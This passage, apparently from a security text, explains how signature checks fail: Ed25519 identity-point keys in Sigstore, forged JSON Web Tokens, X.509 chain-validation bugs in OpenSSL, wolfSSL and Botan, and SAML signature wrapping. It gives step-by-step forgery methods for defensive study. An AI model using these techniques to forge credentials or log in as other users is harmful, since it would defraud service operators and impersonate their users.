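Forgers can also make the message drop out of the equation by choosing a peculiar public key. In Ed25519, a signature consists of a point R and a number s, and the verifier checks that

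sB = R + hA,

where B is a fixed generator, A is the public key and h is a hash of R, A and the message. Suppose that A is the curve's identity point, which acts as zero in addition. Then hA is zero for every h, and the check is reduced to sB = R. On the toy curve, with G as the generator, s = 3 and R = 3G = (10, 6) would satisfy it for every message. On the curve that Ed25519 uses, the identity point has ordinary coordinates, so a certificate can hold it like any other key.

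*No, not RSA-2048*, published by the software security company Chainguard on 3 December 2026, describes a use for such a key, even though it lets everybody else sign in its owner's name. Chainguard had found that Sigstore accepted the identity point as a public key. Sigstore lets open-source projects sign their software without guarding a key for years. A developer logs in, receives a certificate for a new key, signs the software and throws the key away. The certificate lasts about ten minutes.

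Users may check the signature months after the certificate expires, so they need evidence that the developer signed during those ten minutes. Sigstore accepts either an entry in a public log or a timestamp, which is a signed statement from a timestamp service that certain data existed at a certain time.

A timestamp of this kind normally covers the signature and not the signed file. With an ordinary key that is enough, because a signature that existed in March cannot match a file written in June. With the identity point as the key, a single 64-byte signature matches every file. An attacker who steals a developer's login token can use it once to get a certificate for this key in the developer's name, then have the signature timestamped before the ten minutes are up. After that, the attacker can attach the same certificate, signature and timestamp to any new program. The certificate will have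 expired, but the timestamp correctly shows that the signature existed while the certificate was valid.

Unlike the Java and wolfSSL flaws, this one required a stolen token. The token alone would have let the attacker sign for ten minutes, and the flaw removed that time limit. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers fixed their Go, Rust and Python software the same day. The public advisory, GHSA-2j42-fv92-333f, followed on 3 December.

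Chainguard, which sells the scanning tool that found the flaw, argues that neither the handling of the odd key nor the timestamp design was broken on its own, and that tools which examine one project at a time miss such combinations. This fairly describes how the flaw escaped notice, but no honest signer needs the identity point as a key, and an authority that refused to certify it would have prevented the attack regardless of what the timestamps covered.

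A related error was found in a Python cryptography library the same year. Docker's *CVE-2026-26007* explains that the library did not reject public keys of small order, which are points that give zero when added to themselves a few times. With such a key, the term vQ in ECDSA can take only a few values, so a forger can guess it. The problem arises only on curves that have such points.

### Tokens that name their own algorithm and key

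A verifier can also do the arithmetic correctly with an algorithm or key that the forger picked. The clearest cases involve JSON Web Tokens, small pieces of text that web services exchange to identify a user and specify what the user may do. A token has a header, a payload and a signature. The payload might identify the user as "admin" with the role of administrator, and the service that receives the token relies on the signature to confirm this.

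The header names the signature algorithm, and one permitted name is "none", which means the token has no signature. This can be reasonable if something else already protects the data. But if a verifier accepts whatever algorithm the header names, a forger can switch off the check by writing any payload, putting "none" in the header and leaving the signature blank. The security company ARMO notes that this flaw has appeared several times in token libraries over the past decade.

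Authlib, a Python library for building login systems, had this flaw in 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-28802* (2026) lists versions 1.6.5 and 1.6.6 as affected and 1.6.7 as fixed. A user of the library seems to have noticed the problem through their own tests. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-28802* (2026), the tests checked that the application rejected a forged "none" token, but the application accepted the token after an Authlib upgrade, even though nobody had changed the application itself.

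The header can also contain a public key. If the verifier uses that key, the check shows only that whoever wrote the token also signed it. A forger can generate a new key pair, sign the token with the private key and enclose the public one. OSV's *CVE-2026-27962* (2026) records that Authlib versions before 1.6.9 used the enclosed key if the application supplied none. An application could fail to supply a key by accident, for instance if it looked one up, found none and passed the empty result to Authlib. The safe response to a missing key is to reject the token.

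Cisco's JavaScript library node-jose had the same flaw years earlier, catalogued as CVE-2018-0114. Cisco attributed it to following the standard, which allows a token to carry a key. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-287*, a longer advisory on the Authlib flaw, instead calls the behaviour a violation of the standard. The second reading is more convincing, because a key in the header can identify which key made the signature, but the verifier still needs an independent reason to trust that key.

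Authlib's third flaw of the year, CVE-2026-96760, affects a format in which one message can carry a list of signatures. Antipov (2026), in *Authlib проверяет, можно ли вам доверять*, reports that Authlib 1.7.2 and earlier versions accepted a message with an empty list and returned its contents as verified without checking any signatures. Presumably the code rejected a message only if it found a bad signature in the list, and an empty list contains none. Intruder's *CVE-2026-96760* (2026) confirms that the forger needed no key, and dates the public entry to 28 September.

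Only applications that accept this list format were exposed, but Authlib had no fix at the time of disclosure. Antipov writes that CERT/CC, the coordination centre that published the warning as VU#762428, had tried to reach the developer and received no statement. Version 1.7.4 of a companion package, joserfc, already rejected empty lists. Until a fix arrived, applications that used Authlib had to discard unsigned messages themselves before passing the rest on. Antipov also mentions a Java library, pac4j-jwt, which had accepted unsigned tokens that spring, including tokens that gave the sender an administrator's role.

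### Why stronger keys would not have helped

A signature check is supposed to tie a message to a key that the verifier has reason to trust. With two zeros in Java or ECCSI, neither the message nor the key affects the result. The message has no effect when the hash is empty or the key is the identity point, and the trusted key has no effect when the verifier takes the key from the token instead. In the RSA forgeries, both the message and the key still affect the result, but the free space lets the forger avoid the hard part of the calculation.

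None of these forgeries requires solving the difficult mathematical problem, so making that problem harder doesn't prevent them. With RSA, a longer key could even make forgery easier. Bleichenbacher's forgery could be done with pencil and paper for a 3072-bit key because the block had so much free space. Kühn and colleagues needed a computer and many thousands of attempts to forge a signature for a 1024-bit key.

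## How does checking a chain of certificates go wrong?

Chain validation has to connect the key that signed the court order to the court itself, which takes little further mathematics but a great many rules. In the chain

national root → authority for government offices → court

each arrow means that the holder on the left signed the certificate of the holder on the right. The court's certificate, at the end, is called the leaf, and the one in the middle is an intermediate. Usually the verifier has only the root in advance. The leaf and the intermediate arrive with the order, so a forger can write anything in them.

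Under the internet's rules, set out by Cooper and colleagues, the verifier checks signatures, issuers' names, dates and revocation all the way from a trust anchor to the leaf. It must also establish that the certificates permit what their holders have done with them:

- Every intermediate belongs to an authority. A field called Basic Constraints records this as CA:TRUE or CA:FALSE, and can also limit how many more authorities may follow.
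- Each key is allowed its present use. A Key Usage field may list the permitted uses, and an authority's list must include signing certificates.
- All names respect any name constraints, which are limits that an authority has placed on the names below it. The root might restrict the government authority to names ending in gov.example.

If an issuer has marked a field as critical and the verifier cannot process it, the verifier must reject the certificate. Some part of the software must also check that the name in the leaf certificate matches the name the application expected. A chain that fails only one of these checks can still be a forgery.

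### Ordinary certificates that issued others

In August 2002 a message to a security mailing list, Benham's *IE SSL Vulnerability* (2002), reported that Internet Explorer did not check Basic Constraints properly. (Mike Benham is better known as Moxie Marlinspike, who later created the messaging app Signal.) Anyone with an ordinary website certificate could therefore act as an authority. Suppose a bakery has bought a certificate for its website. It could use its own private key to sign a certificate in the court's name:

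trusted root → bakery → court

Both signatures in this chain were genuine, but the root authority had confirmed only that the bakery owned its website, not that the bakery could vouch for anyone else. The browser showed no warning, though a user who opened the certificate viewer would have seen the bakery in the chain.

Versions 5 and 5.5 of the browser accepted any such chain. Version 6 rejected it if the middle certificate had a critical field with the value CA:FALSE, but accepted it if the field was missing. According to Benham, the certificate authority Thawte tended to include the field, while VeriSign usually left it out. A forger could therefore fool version 6 by buying a certificate from VeriSign.

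Pidgorny, replying on the same list, had described part of the problem earlier and reported that Microsoft knew about it but had no plans to fix it. He also pointed out that certificates in the oldest version of the X.509 format have no Basic Constraints field. According to a later post archived by OpenNET, software therefore cannot tell whether somebody has used a website's certificate as an authority's. That is true, but the software can still reject the chain. Netscape 4 and Mozilla were not vulnerable. Under the rules Cooper and colleagues published six years later, a certificate in the current format must have the field with the value CA:TRUE before it can vouch for another. For an older format, the verifier must confirm the holder's status some other way or reject the chain.

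The error affected software beyond a single browser. Tenable's *CVE-2002-0862* lists Windows versions from 98 to XP and several Microsoft programs for the Mac as affected. Acunetix's *OpenSSL Improper Authentication Vulnerability CVE-2009-0653* attributes the same omission to an early version of OpenSSL, probably 0.9.6. Much of the internet uses the OpenSSL library for secure connections.

OpenSSL later added the check, but in 2015 new code brought the problem back. A certificate can have several possible chains, because authorities often get more than one root to certify the same key so that old and new devices can each find a root they trust. Starting with versions 1.0.1n and 1.0.2b, OpenSSL looked for an alternative chain if its first attempt to build one failed. An advisory from OpenSSL (2015) explains that an error in this second attempt let untrusted certificates bypass some checks,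 including the one for CA:TRUE, which meant the bakery could issue certificates again.

Adam Langley and David Benjamin of Google reported the flaw, CVE-2015-1793, on 24 June, and OpenSSL released a fix on 9 July. Only four releases had the error. A test that presented the bakery's chain in the simplest way might well have missed it, because the forgery worked only if the first attempt to build a chain failed.

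### One certificate, two names

A verifier can apply every rule and still accept a forgery if it misreads the certificate. In 2009, *PKI Layer Cake*, by Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, described several ways to make a certificate authority and a browser read different names in the same bytes, a mismatch called a parser differential. Benham, by then publishing as Marlinspike, independently presented the simplest of these methods that summer.

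It uses a byte with the value zero, also called a null character. A certificate stores the length of a name before the name itself, so a zero byte in the middle is just another character. But programs written in C, as many verifiers are, traditionally treat a zero byte as the end of a piece of text. Suppose a forger who owns forger.example requests a certificate for this name:

- Bytes in the certificate: court.example, a zero byte, .forger.example
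- What the authority reads: a name that belongs to forger.example
- What the browser reads: court.example

The authority asks the owner of forger.example, who is the forger, for approval and then signs the certificate. Internet Explorer and Firefox used to accept such a certificate for the court's website. Firefox also accepted an asterisk before the zero byte as a match for every website.

The forger could also put several website addresses in one certificate, each in its own "Common Name" field. Kaminsky and colleagues found that OpenSSL returned only the first name, Firefox trusted only the last, and Internet Explorer trusted them all. If the forger listed their own website first and someone else's last, an authority that checked the name with OpenSSL would see only the forger's site and approve the request, but both browsers would accept the certificate for the other site.

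A third method disguised the label of a field in the certificate's name. Each field has a numerical label, and the label for Common Name is 2.5.4.3. The Windows library also accepted 2.5.4.18446744073709551619 as Common Name. The last part of that label is 2⁶⁴ + 3, and a 64-bit counter wraps round to zero at 2⁶⁴, so the library read it as 3. An authority that handled large numbers correctly would not recognise the label. Authorities cannot verify most of what applicants put in these fields, such as a department, so they tended to ignore fields they did not recognise.

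In all three cases the authority signed the certificate, so it is debatable who should have prevented the forgery. Kaminsky and colleagues divided the repairs among browser makers, library maintainers and authorities. Authorities can refuse to sign strange names, but by some counts there were more than 200 authorities, and a forger needs only one careless one. A repair in the verifier protects its users whatever the authorities do.

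Reading certificates strictly would cause problems too, because many certificates in use are malformed. Barenghi, Mainardi and Pelosi (2018), in *Systematic Parsing of X.509*, wrote a formal grammar for certificates and used it to check 11 million collected from web servers. About 21.5 per cent broke the rules of the format. Seven widely used libraries each accepted between 631,000 and 1,156,000 of the malformed certificates. Sloppy software, rather than forgers, presumably produced most of these, and a library that suddenly rejected them would look broken to its users. But accepting malformed certificates can let an attacker impersonate a website. Barenghi and colleagues did this against OpenSSL and BoringSSL, Google's version of OpenSSL, using one of the malformations they had found in real certificates.

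### Errors that counted as success

In March 2014 the maintainers of GnuTLS, a library used in many Linux programs, fixed a flaw catalogued as CVE-2014-0092. One of its functions checked whether a certificate belonged to an authority. It was supposed to return 1 for yes and 0 for no, but if something went wrong during the check, it returned a negative error code. The code that called the function only tested whether the answer was zero:

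- 1, an authority: not zero, so continue
- 0, not an authority: zero, so reject
- a negative number, check failed: not zero, so continue

A forger could therefore benefit from a certificate that caused an error in the check. Each piece of code was reasonable by itself. Many C functions return negative numbers for errors, and many others return 0 for "no", but this function did both.

Apple had fixed a similar error about ten days earlier, CVE-2014-1266. Its code for secure connections went through a series of steps, each followed by an instruction to jump to the end, "goto fail", if the step had reported an error. Somebody had duplicated one of those lines, and the second copy had no condition attached. The program always jumped at that point, before it had checked the signature and while its record of errors was still empty, so it reported success:

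hash the data → no error → jump to the end → (signature check never reached) → "valid"

Apple's software validated the certificate chain correctly but skipped the check that the server holds the private key for its certificate. An attacker who controlled the victim's network could therefore present the court's real certificate, which is public, without having the court's private key.

In 2026 Anthropic and the security firm Calif reported that wolfSSL also skipped a signature check, and in this case the skipped check was part of chain validation. The flaw, CVE-2026-5501, was in a function that imitates OpenSSL's certificate check so that programs written for OpenSSL can use wolfSSL instead. NVD's *CVE-2026-5501 Detail* describes the chain that a forger would present:

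trusted root → bakery (CA:FALSE) → court (signature not checked)

This looks like the chain from 2002, but wolfSSL did check Basic Constraints. If the middle certificate belonged to an authority, the function then checked the signature on the leaf. If not, it took a branch that neither checked the signature nor stopped the program, so the forger could fill the leaf's signature with random bytes. In 2002 the bakery had to sign the forged certificate with its own private key. Here the forger does not seem to need that key, so a copy of the certificate that the bakery's website sends to every visitor should be enough.

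The first repair, in version 5.9.1, made the function stop and return a failure, but only for some applications. An application can give the library a callback, a function that the library runs whenever it finds an error. If the callback returns 1, the library carries on. Programmers use this to collect all the errors in a chain and show them together, or to tolerate a particular error they consider harmless. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-K8YY7WWS · wolfSSL*, wolfSSL 5.9.1 still skipped the signature check if the callback returned 1.

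Calif gave the same forged chain and the same callback to both libraries. OpenSSL reported three errors: the intermediate certificate did not belong to an authority, its key was not allowed to sign certificates, and the signature on the leaf was wrong. wolfSSL reported only the first. A callback that returns 1 for every error is risky with any library, and a careful application would not ignore the error that wolfSSL reported. But an application that tolerated a badly labelled intermediate and still insisted on correct signatures would have rejected the forgery with OpenSSL and accepted it with wolfSSL. The second fix, dated 7 May, makes the function check the signature even if the callback ignores the first error.

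### Strangers treated as trust anchors

A verifier can misjudge whether a chain starts at a trust anchor, even though it already has a copy of every root it trusts. CurveBall showed that Windows could make this mistake because it compared public keys but not their generators. In 2026, Botan, a C++ cryptography library, turned out to compare even less.

Botan had a function called certificate_known. A programmer would expect it to show whether a given certificate is in the store of trusted certificates. In fact, as NVD's *CVE-2026-34580 Detail* explains, it returned "true" if the store contained any certificate with the same holder's name and, where present, the same Subject Key Identifier. That identifier is an optional label that helps software find the right certificate, and whoever writes a certificate chooses both the label and the name. In version 3.11.0 the maintainers extended chain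 validation with code that relied on what the function's name suggests. A forged leaf that copied the name and label of a trusted root then passed as the root itself:

- Genuine chain: trusted root → authority → court website
- Forged chain: a single certificate with the root's name, the forger's key and the address of the court's website

The remaining checks, described in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan*, did not catch the forgery because they examined only the forged certificate. Botan checked the certificate's signature with the key in the same certificate. It skipped the check for authority status, which does not apply to a chain of one. It compared the website's address with the address that the forger had written. Its revocation check covered only certificates below the trust anchor, and there were none, so it did not run. Botan never loaded the real root's public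 key or name constraints.

Anthropic's model Claude found the flaw, and the company reported it on 27 March 2026. Botan's maintainers acknowledged it the same day and released a patch on 6 April. Anthropic suggested that Botan either compare the whole certificate with the one in the store or replace the received certificate in the chain with the stored one. The second repair resembles what the two McAfee engineers recommended after CurveBall. It is more robust because, even if Botan mistook a forged certificate for the stored one, it would then check with the real root's key, and the forger cannot pass that check.

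wolfSSL had a different problem: it could forget to stop trusting a certificate. To check the signature on a leaf, its OpenSSL-style function temporarily added each intermediate it had received to its internal list of trusted issuers. If the intermediate turned out not to lead to a trusted root, the function was supposed to remove it and reject the chain. Villa, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Chai*, found with an AI-based testing system that the removal step looked for the intermediate by its Subject Key Identifier. If the certificate had no such label, the step found nothing to remove:

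1. forger's authority → court: signature correct, authority temporarily trusted
2. trusted root → forger's authority: no such link, so remove the authority from the list
3. no label, nothing removed
4. forger's authority → court: issuer on the trusted list, accept

CVE-2026-11310 is a flaw in wolfSSL versions 5.8.4 to 5.9.1 that a forger could exploit without a certificate from anyone. wolfSSL even accepted chains with a tampered signature on the intermediate certificate.

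The same researchers reported CVE-2026-11999, a separate error in the same function. NVD's *CVE-2026-11999 Detail* explains that wolfSSL followed a chain upwards for at most 100 steps by default and then returned the result of the last signature it had checked. A forger could supply a longer chain of invented authorities, each correctly signed by the one above:

(never reached: a trusted root) … → authority 101 → authority 100 → … → authority 1 → court

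wolfSSL ran out of steps while everything still looked fine, and returned "valid". It should have asked whether the chain had reached a trust anchor. wolfSSL fixed both flaws in version 5.9.2.

Sources disagree somewhat on how many people these two flaws put at risk. Villa and colleagues call the first an unconditional vulnerability that needs no unusual configuration, in a library that runs on billions of devices. NVD's *CVE-2026-11310 Detail* limits the flaw to copies of wolfSSL built with the OpenSSL-style functions, and to applications that call this function directly with intermediate certificates from outside. wolfSSL's own code for secure connections did not use the function by default. The figure of billions is therefore a poor guide to the number of exposed devices.

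The restriction is less reassuring for signed documents, however. NVD's list of exposed uses includes signed email, signed firmware, tokens that carry certificates, and CMS, a general signature format that PDF files also use. The internet provider's AI system checks files rather than connections. If its validation library had passed the certificates in a PDF to this function, a forger could have invented a certificate authority, used it to certify a key in the court's name, and signed an order with that key.

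### Why the rules invite such errors

Many of these mistakes involve fields that a certificate may leave out. The correct response depends on which field is missing. If an intermediate certificate in the current format lacks Basic Constraints, the verifier must conclude that the holder is not an authority. If Key Usage is missing, the verifier must treat every use as allowed, according to the wolfSSL release notes reproduced by the software packager bsiegert (2026) in *CVS commit*. If the Subject Key Identifier is missing, the verifier should conclude nothing, because that field is only a search aid. A programmer who applies the rule for one of these fields to another will either reject good certificates or accept bad ones.

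Exceptions make checking a chain harder. Until version 5.9.2, wolfSSL's OpenSSL-style function skipped the Key Usage check for intermediates in the received chain, so it accepted an authority whose certificate explicitly lacked permission to sign others. Skipping the check is sensible for roots that an administrator has installed by hand, but wolfSSL's programmers had apparently let the exemption cover certificates supplied by strangers.

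The rules are also spread across several documents, which Barenghi and colleagues list as the X.509 standard (dating from 1988), a series of internet specifications that refine it, and further standards for the notation and the encoding. Some of the rules are written in that formal notation and some in ordinary English. Whether one part of a certificate is correct can depend on another part, which rules out most automatic parser generators. The libraries therefore relied on handwritten code, which is difficult to test for correctness.

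One rule can need several pieces of code. Name constraints apply to web addresses, domain names and numerical internet addresses, among others, and wolfSSL's list of known vulnerabilities for 2026 includes failures for all three. The library read the limits on web addresses but did not enforce them. It let certificates with a wildcard, such as *.example.com, escape the limits on domain names, and it missed forbidden domain names in a certificate's Common Name field. In some configurations it ignored the limits on numerical addresses. These flaws are less serious than a forged root, because the forger needs the cooperation or the key of a restricted authority, but they defeat the rule's purpose of restricting that authority.

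A similarly small error affected checks for revoked certificates. Authorities identify certificates by serial number, and wolfSSL could apply an authority's answer about one certificate to another it had issued if the first serial number matched the beginning of the second. If the court's stolen certificate were numbered 4F219C and the authority had confirmed that 4F21 was good, wolfSSL could accept the stolen certificate too.

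Cooper and colleagues leave the search for a chain to programmers, which is the largest gap in the specification. When several chains are possible and the first one fails, the verifier has to undo what it did and try another. OpenSSL's 2015 error was in the second attempt. wolfSSL had two errors. In one it failed to undo the first attempt, and in the other it ran out of steps. Botan's error was in the code that assembled possible chains. All three libraries mixed searching with decisions about trust, so a mistake that should only have made them miss a good chain made them accept a bad one.

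Programmers also rely on what other people's functions appear to do. The name certificate_known suggested a comparison that Botan never made. wolfSSL imitates OpenSSL, so programmers expect every function to behave as the original does, including which errors it passes to a callback. Programmers who wrote an application for OpenSSL could have tested it thoroughly and found nothing wrong, because the error appeared only after somebody replaced OpenSSL with wolfSSL.

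## How can a valid signature vouch for text that nobody signed?

In the cases so far, the verifier should have returned "invalid", but signature wrapping works even when the verifier makes no mistake. The court did sign something in the file, its certificate is in order, and the verifier correctly returns "valid", but the application then reads unsigned text from elsewhere in the same file.

Most known examples involve XML, a text format that stores a document as nested elements. Each element has a name, such as "order", and may have an ID.

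### What an XML signature covers

Older signature formats compute one hash of the whole document and attach the signature to it. *On Breaking SAML* (2012), by Somorovsky, Mayer and colleagues, explains that an XML signature can cover the whole file or a single element, and can sit inside the signed element, around it or somewhere else. The signature therefore needs a pointer to the element it covers, often the element's ID.

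To sign an order with the ID 123, the court's software does the following:

1. It rewrites the order in canonical form and hashes it.
2. It puts the hash and the pointer #123 into a small block called SignedInfo.
3. It rewrites SignedInfo in canonical form and signs it with the court's private key.

The court signs SignedInfo with its private key, and the hash inside SignedInfo ties that signature to the order. The verifier finds element 123, hashes its canonical form and compares the result with the hash in SignedInfo. It also checks the signature on SignedInfo with the court's public key. If the signature sits inside the order, the signing and verifying programs both leave it out when they hash the order.

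A pointer to an element's ID works wherever the element is. McIntosh and Austel (2005), in *XML Signature Element Wrapping Attacks and Countermeasures*, note that this can be useful, because an office can copy a signed element into a new document without breaking the signature. But it also means the signature protects the element's contents but not its location.

### A forged order with a genuine signature

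Suppose the court sends its orders as XML files. One of them tells the internet provider to preserve some messages:

```
message
    order ID=123      "Keep customer A's messages for 90 days."
    signature         covers #123
```

A forger who obtains this file can rearrange it:

```
message
    order ID=999      "Send customer B's messages to this address."
    attachment
        order ID=123  "Keep customer A's messages for 90 days."
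    signature         covers #123
```

The verifier follows the pointer to element 123, which is now inside the attachment. The court's words are unchanged, so the hash matches and the verifier returns "valid". The application then searches for an order and takes the first one it finds, which is the forger's element 999. The verifier never checks that element because nothing in the signature refers to it.

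Real applications have worked this way. ipsec.pl reproduces code from a 2012 bug report for JIRA, a project management program. The code collected every element with the right name and used the first, presumably because the programmer expected only one.

McIntosh and Austel, of IBM, came across the problem when another group in an industry standards body asked them how best to sign one part of a message. Their example is a paid request for a share price. The attacker moves the customer's signed request for "IBM" into an invented element called Wrapper, which the receiving software ignores, and puts a request for "MBI" in its place. McIntosh proposed a warning for the relevant standard in June 2005. An email by Nadalin (2005) quotes the draft's statement that pointers to IDs "do not protect the location" of an element.

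One remedy is to require the signed element to be exactly where the application will look for its instructions. McIntosh and Austel found that this works for parts that every message must have, but not for optional ones. In another example, the customer also signs a reply address. The attacker moves the address into the wrapper, so the application finds none where it looks and sends the answer to whoever delivered the request. Wrapping can therefore remove text as well as replace it. In a court order, the missing text might be an exemption or an expiry date. McIntosh and Austel proposed stricter rules for such cases, but they found ways around some of them and left the general problem open.

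### Breaking SAML

Wrapping has done most of its damage in the Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML), an XML format for logging in. SAML lets an employee log in once, with the employer's identity provider, and then use many websites without separate passwords. The identity provider signs a short statement, called an assertion, that gives the employee's name or email address, and sends it to the website through the employee's browser. The employee can therefore edit the assertion before it reaches the website, and only the signature stops them from replacing their name with an administrator's.

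Somorovsky and colleagues tested 14 SAML systems and broke 11 of them by wrapping. The 11 included Salesforce, an IBM security gateway and OpenSAML, a widely used library. A twelfth, OpenAthens, resisted wrapping, but its Java version accepted messages with the signature removed. Only Microsoft's system and SimpleSAMLphp, an open-source program, passed every test.

The attacker needed one signed assertion, which could be expired. An ordinary customer of the identity provider could use their own. Signing the whole message instead of just the assertion did not reliably prevent the attack, because in three of the systems the researchers could put the entire signed message inside a forged one.

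OpenSAML compared the ID of the element it had verified with the ID of the element it was about to use, and it rejected messages in which two elements had the same ID. But the XML library it relied on failed to check for duplicate IDs in parts of the message reserved for extensions. The researchers hid the genuine assertion there and gave the forged one the same ID, so the comparison succeeded.

Salesforce responded to the study by rejecting any message that contained more than one assertion. The researchers could not get round this by hand. A few months later they finished a program that generated wrapping attacks automatically, and it succeeded by putting the genuine assertion inside an element that normally holds a web address. Salesforce's next repair withstood all their attacks, but the company did not reveal how it worked.

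*Verification of SAML Tokens* (2014) reports a follow-up two years later, in which 11 of 22 implementations were vulnerable to wrapping. The sample was larger, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but wrapping was still common nine years after McIntosh and Austel described it.

### Two parsers in one verifier

OneLogin, a company that sells login services, published SAML toolkits for several programming languages. In the 2012 study, every wrapping variant that the researchers had found for messages with a signed assertion worked against these toolkits. The toolkits also failed to check what kind of document the provider had signed, so the researchers were able to log in using the signature from a publicly available file that described the provider's settings.

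The Ruby toolkit, ruby-saml, had a similar flaw in 2024. According to Tenable's *CVE-2024-45409*, an attacker with any SAML document signed by the identity provider could log in as any user. The maintainers fixed this in versions 1.17.0 and 1.12.3, one for each release line they supported.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, was then considering ruby-saml for its own logins and invited outside researchers to attack it. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* reports that a researcher known as ahacker1 and a member of GitHub's security team both noticed that ruby-saml used two XML parsers, REXML and Nokogiri, while checking a single signature. Each looked for a parser differential they could exploit and found one.

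The table shows how ruby-saml divided the work, and what a forger could supply:

| Check | Read with Nokogiri | Read with REXML | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | genuine SignedInfo | genuine signature value | match |
| Hash | forged assertion | hash of the forged assertion | match |

The forged file contained two signature blocks. Nokogiri found the one with the genuine SignedInfo, and REXML found the other, which held a copy of the genuine signature value and a hash that the forger had calculated. Both checks succeeded because ruby-saml compared the forged assertion with the forger's hash instead of the one the identity provider had signed.

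GitHub points out that ruby-saml had already extracted the genuine SignedInfo to check its signature. If it had also taken the hash from that SignedInfo, it would have been secure against these attacks even with two parsers.

The repair took four months. On 12 November 2024, eight days after the first report, GitHub found a second parser differential that bypassed the planned fix for the first. Removing one of the parsers would have broken applications that relied on ruby-saml's existing behaviour, so the maintainer kept both. The fixed versions, 1.18.0 and 1.12.4, came out in March 2025.

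OSV's *CVE-2025-25291* (2025) attributes the first flaw to the handling of document type declarations, an old XML feature that defines a document's structure. GitLab's *CVE-2025-25292* (2025) attributes the second to namespaces, the labels that show which standard an element's name comes from. The OSV entry also lists omniauth-saml, which uses ruby-saml, as affected.

The security company PortSwigger had found these weaknesses independently. Its *SAML roulette* describes one attack in which ruby-saml parsed a file, wrote it out as text and parsed it again. REXML replaced single quotation marks with double ones when it wrote the text, and in a carefully prepared file this changed which assertion the next parser found. PortSwigger combined the two flaws to gain administrator access to GitLab, a software development platform, without an account. GitLab and ruby-saml released fixes at the same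 time.

### A hash of nothing

Version 1.12.4 rejected files that contained document type declarations or were not well-formed XML. This stopped the attacks PortSwigger already had, but the software still used both parsers. In December 2025, PortSwigger's *The Fragile Lock* described new ways to make the parsers find different signature blocks without using document type declarations.

PortSwigger's researcher then ran into an obstacle. Before hashing the assertion, ruby-saml removed the signature block that Nokogiri had found. In the new attack, the forged block, which contained the forged hash, stayed inside the assertion. The forger would therefore have needed a hash of text that already contained that hash, which is infeasible to find.

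The attack made canonicalization fail. XML namespaces use web addresses as labels. A document with a shortened address is still well-formed XML, but libxml2, the library Nokogiri used, could not canonicalize it and reported an error. Nokogiri ignored the error and returned an empty string. ruby-saml then hashed the empty string as if it were the assertion.

The hash of an empty string is always the same. With SHA-256, a common hash function, it begins e3b0c442, and anyone can look up the rest. The forger writes this hash into the file, and it matches no matter what the forged assertion contains. PortSwigger calls the technique void canonicalization. It resembles the wolfSSL flaw in which the verifier continued with an empty hash.

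The error could also turn SignedInfo into an empty string. The verifier would then check the provider's signature on an empty string, and a forger who had obtained such a signature could use it with any assertion. PortSwigger suggests that an identity provider could produce one by accident if its own software hit the same error while signing an error message.

NVD's *CVE-2025-66567 Detail* attributes the new parser differential to an incomplete fix for the March namespace flaw. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-66568* (2025) covers the empty-string flaw. Both flaws affected ruby-saml up to version 1.12.4. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025) and *CVE-2025-66568* (2025) list version 1.18.0 as unaffected, so anyone who had installed it in March was already protected against both. PortSwigger demonstrated the attack on GitLab 17.8.4, which the March release 17.8.5 had replaced.

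Other libraries were vulnerable to void canonicalization too:

| Library | Language | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ruby-saml, up to 1.12.4 | Ruby | affected; 1.18.0 is safe |
| xmlseclibs 3.1.3 | PHP | affected; fixed in 3.1.4 |
| php-saml | PHP | affected through xmlseclibs; fixed in 2.21.1, 3.8.1 and 4.3.1 |
| XMLSec Library | C | not affected |
| Shibboleth xmlsectool | Java | not affected |

Debian's *CVE-2025-66578* lists the fixed version of xmlseclibs and a simple workaround, which is to reject the document if canonicalization returns an error or an empty result. Averlon's *GHSA-5j8p-438x-rgg5*, a copy of the php-saml project's advisory, lists the fixed versions of php-saml and gives the xmlseclibs flaw a different number, CVE-2025-66475.

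PortSwigger concluded that SAML libraries need extensive restructuring, not just small repairs. The 1.12 line supports this, since its March repair held for only nine months. But version 1.18.0 resisted the December attacks, even though GitHub says it also still had two parsers. This fits GitHub's view that the deeper error was the missing link between the hash and the signature, though the GitLab entries don't include the reason the two versions differed.

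### Finding something the provider has signed

The attacks on ruby-saml required a document signed with the right key, and sources disagree about how hard such a document is to get. Somorovsky and colleagues thought it was easy, because an attacker could register with the identity provider and receive their own signed assertion. PortSwigger calls it extremely difficult to obtain an assertion for an arbitrary website, and adds that most websites accept each assertion only once. Both can be right, because a provider that serves the public will sign an assertion for anyone who registers, while a company's private provider signs them only for its staff.

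The December attack makes the disagreement less important, because any XML document signed with the same key will do. PortSwigger lists three public sources:

- Some providers publish a signed file describing their SAML settings, though most leave it unsigned.
- Some providers sign error messages, so an attacker can send a deliberately faulty request and keep the reply.
- Major providers almost always publish a signed settings file for WS-Federation, an older login system that they also support.

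A court would be more vulnerable than a private identity provider if it signed public judgments in XML with the same key as its orders, because a forger could download the necessary signature from the court's website.

### Deleting words from a signed sentence

A forger can also change what an application reads without adding a second order. XML files may contain comments, which are notes for human readers. The usual form of canonicalization removes comments before hashing, so anyone can insert one into a signed document without invalidating the signature.

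Suppose the court signs the sentence "Do not disclose customer A's messages." A forger inserts a comment after "not". The verifier removes the comment, hashes the original sentence and returns "valid". But an XML parser may store the sentence as three pieces:

- text: "Do not"
- comment
- text: "disclose customer A's messages."

An application that keeps only the last piece of text reads an order to disclose. Okta's *A Breakdown of the New SAML Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* describes the real vulnerability, which Kelby Ludwig of Duo Security reported in 2018. In Okta's example, a user with the address not-an-admin@okta.com inserts a comment after "not-an-" and logs in as admin@okta.com. Several popular SAML libraries were vulnerable.

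Node-SAML, a JavaScript library, had a related flaw in 2025, CVE-2025-54419. *CVE-2025-54419* (Trojanowska-Korepta, 2026) traces the flaw to processing instructions, a rarely used XML feature for passing information to software. Canonicalization should preserve them, but the library that checked signatures for Node-SAML treated the words inside them as ordinary text. A different parser, which extracted the user's name, discarded those words.

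An attacker could therefore register as "fakeadmin", receive a signed assertion and turn "fake" into a processing instruction. The verifier still hashed "fakeadmin", which matched the signature, but the application read "admin". The attacker could hide "Do not" in the court's sentence in the same way.

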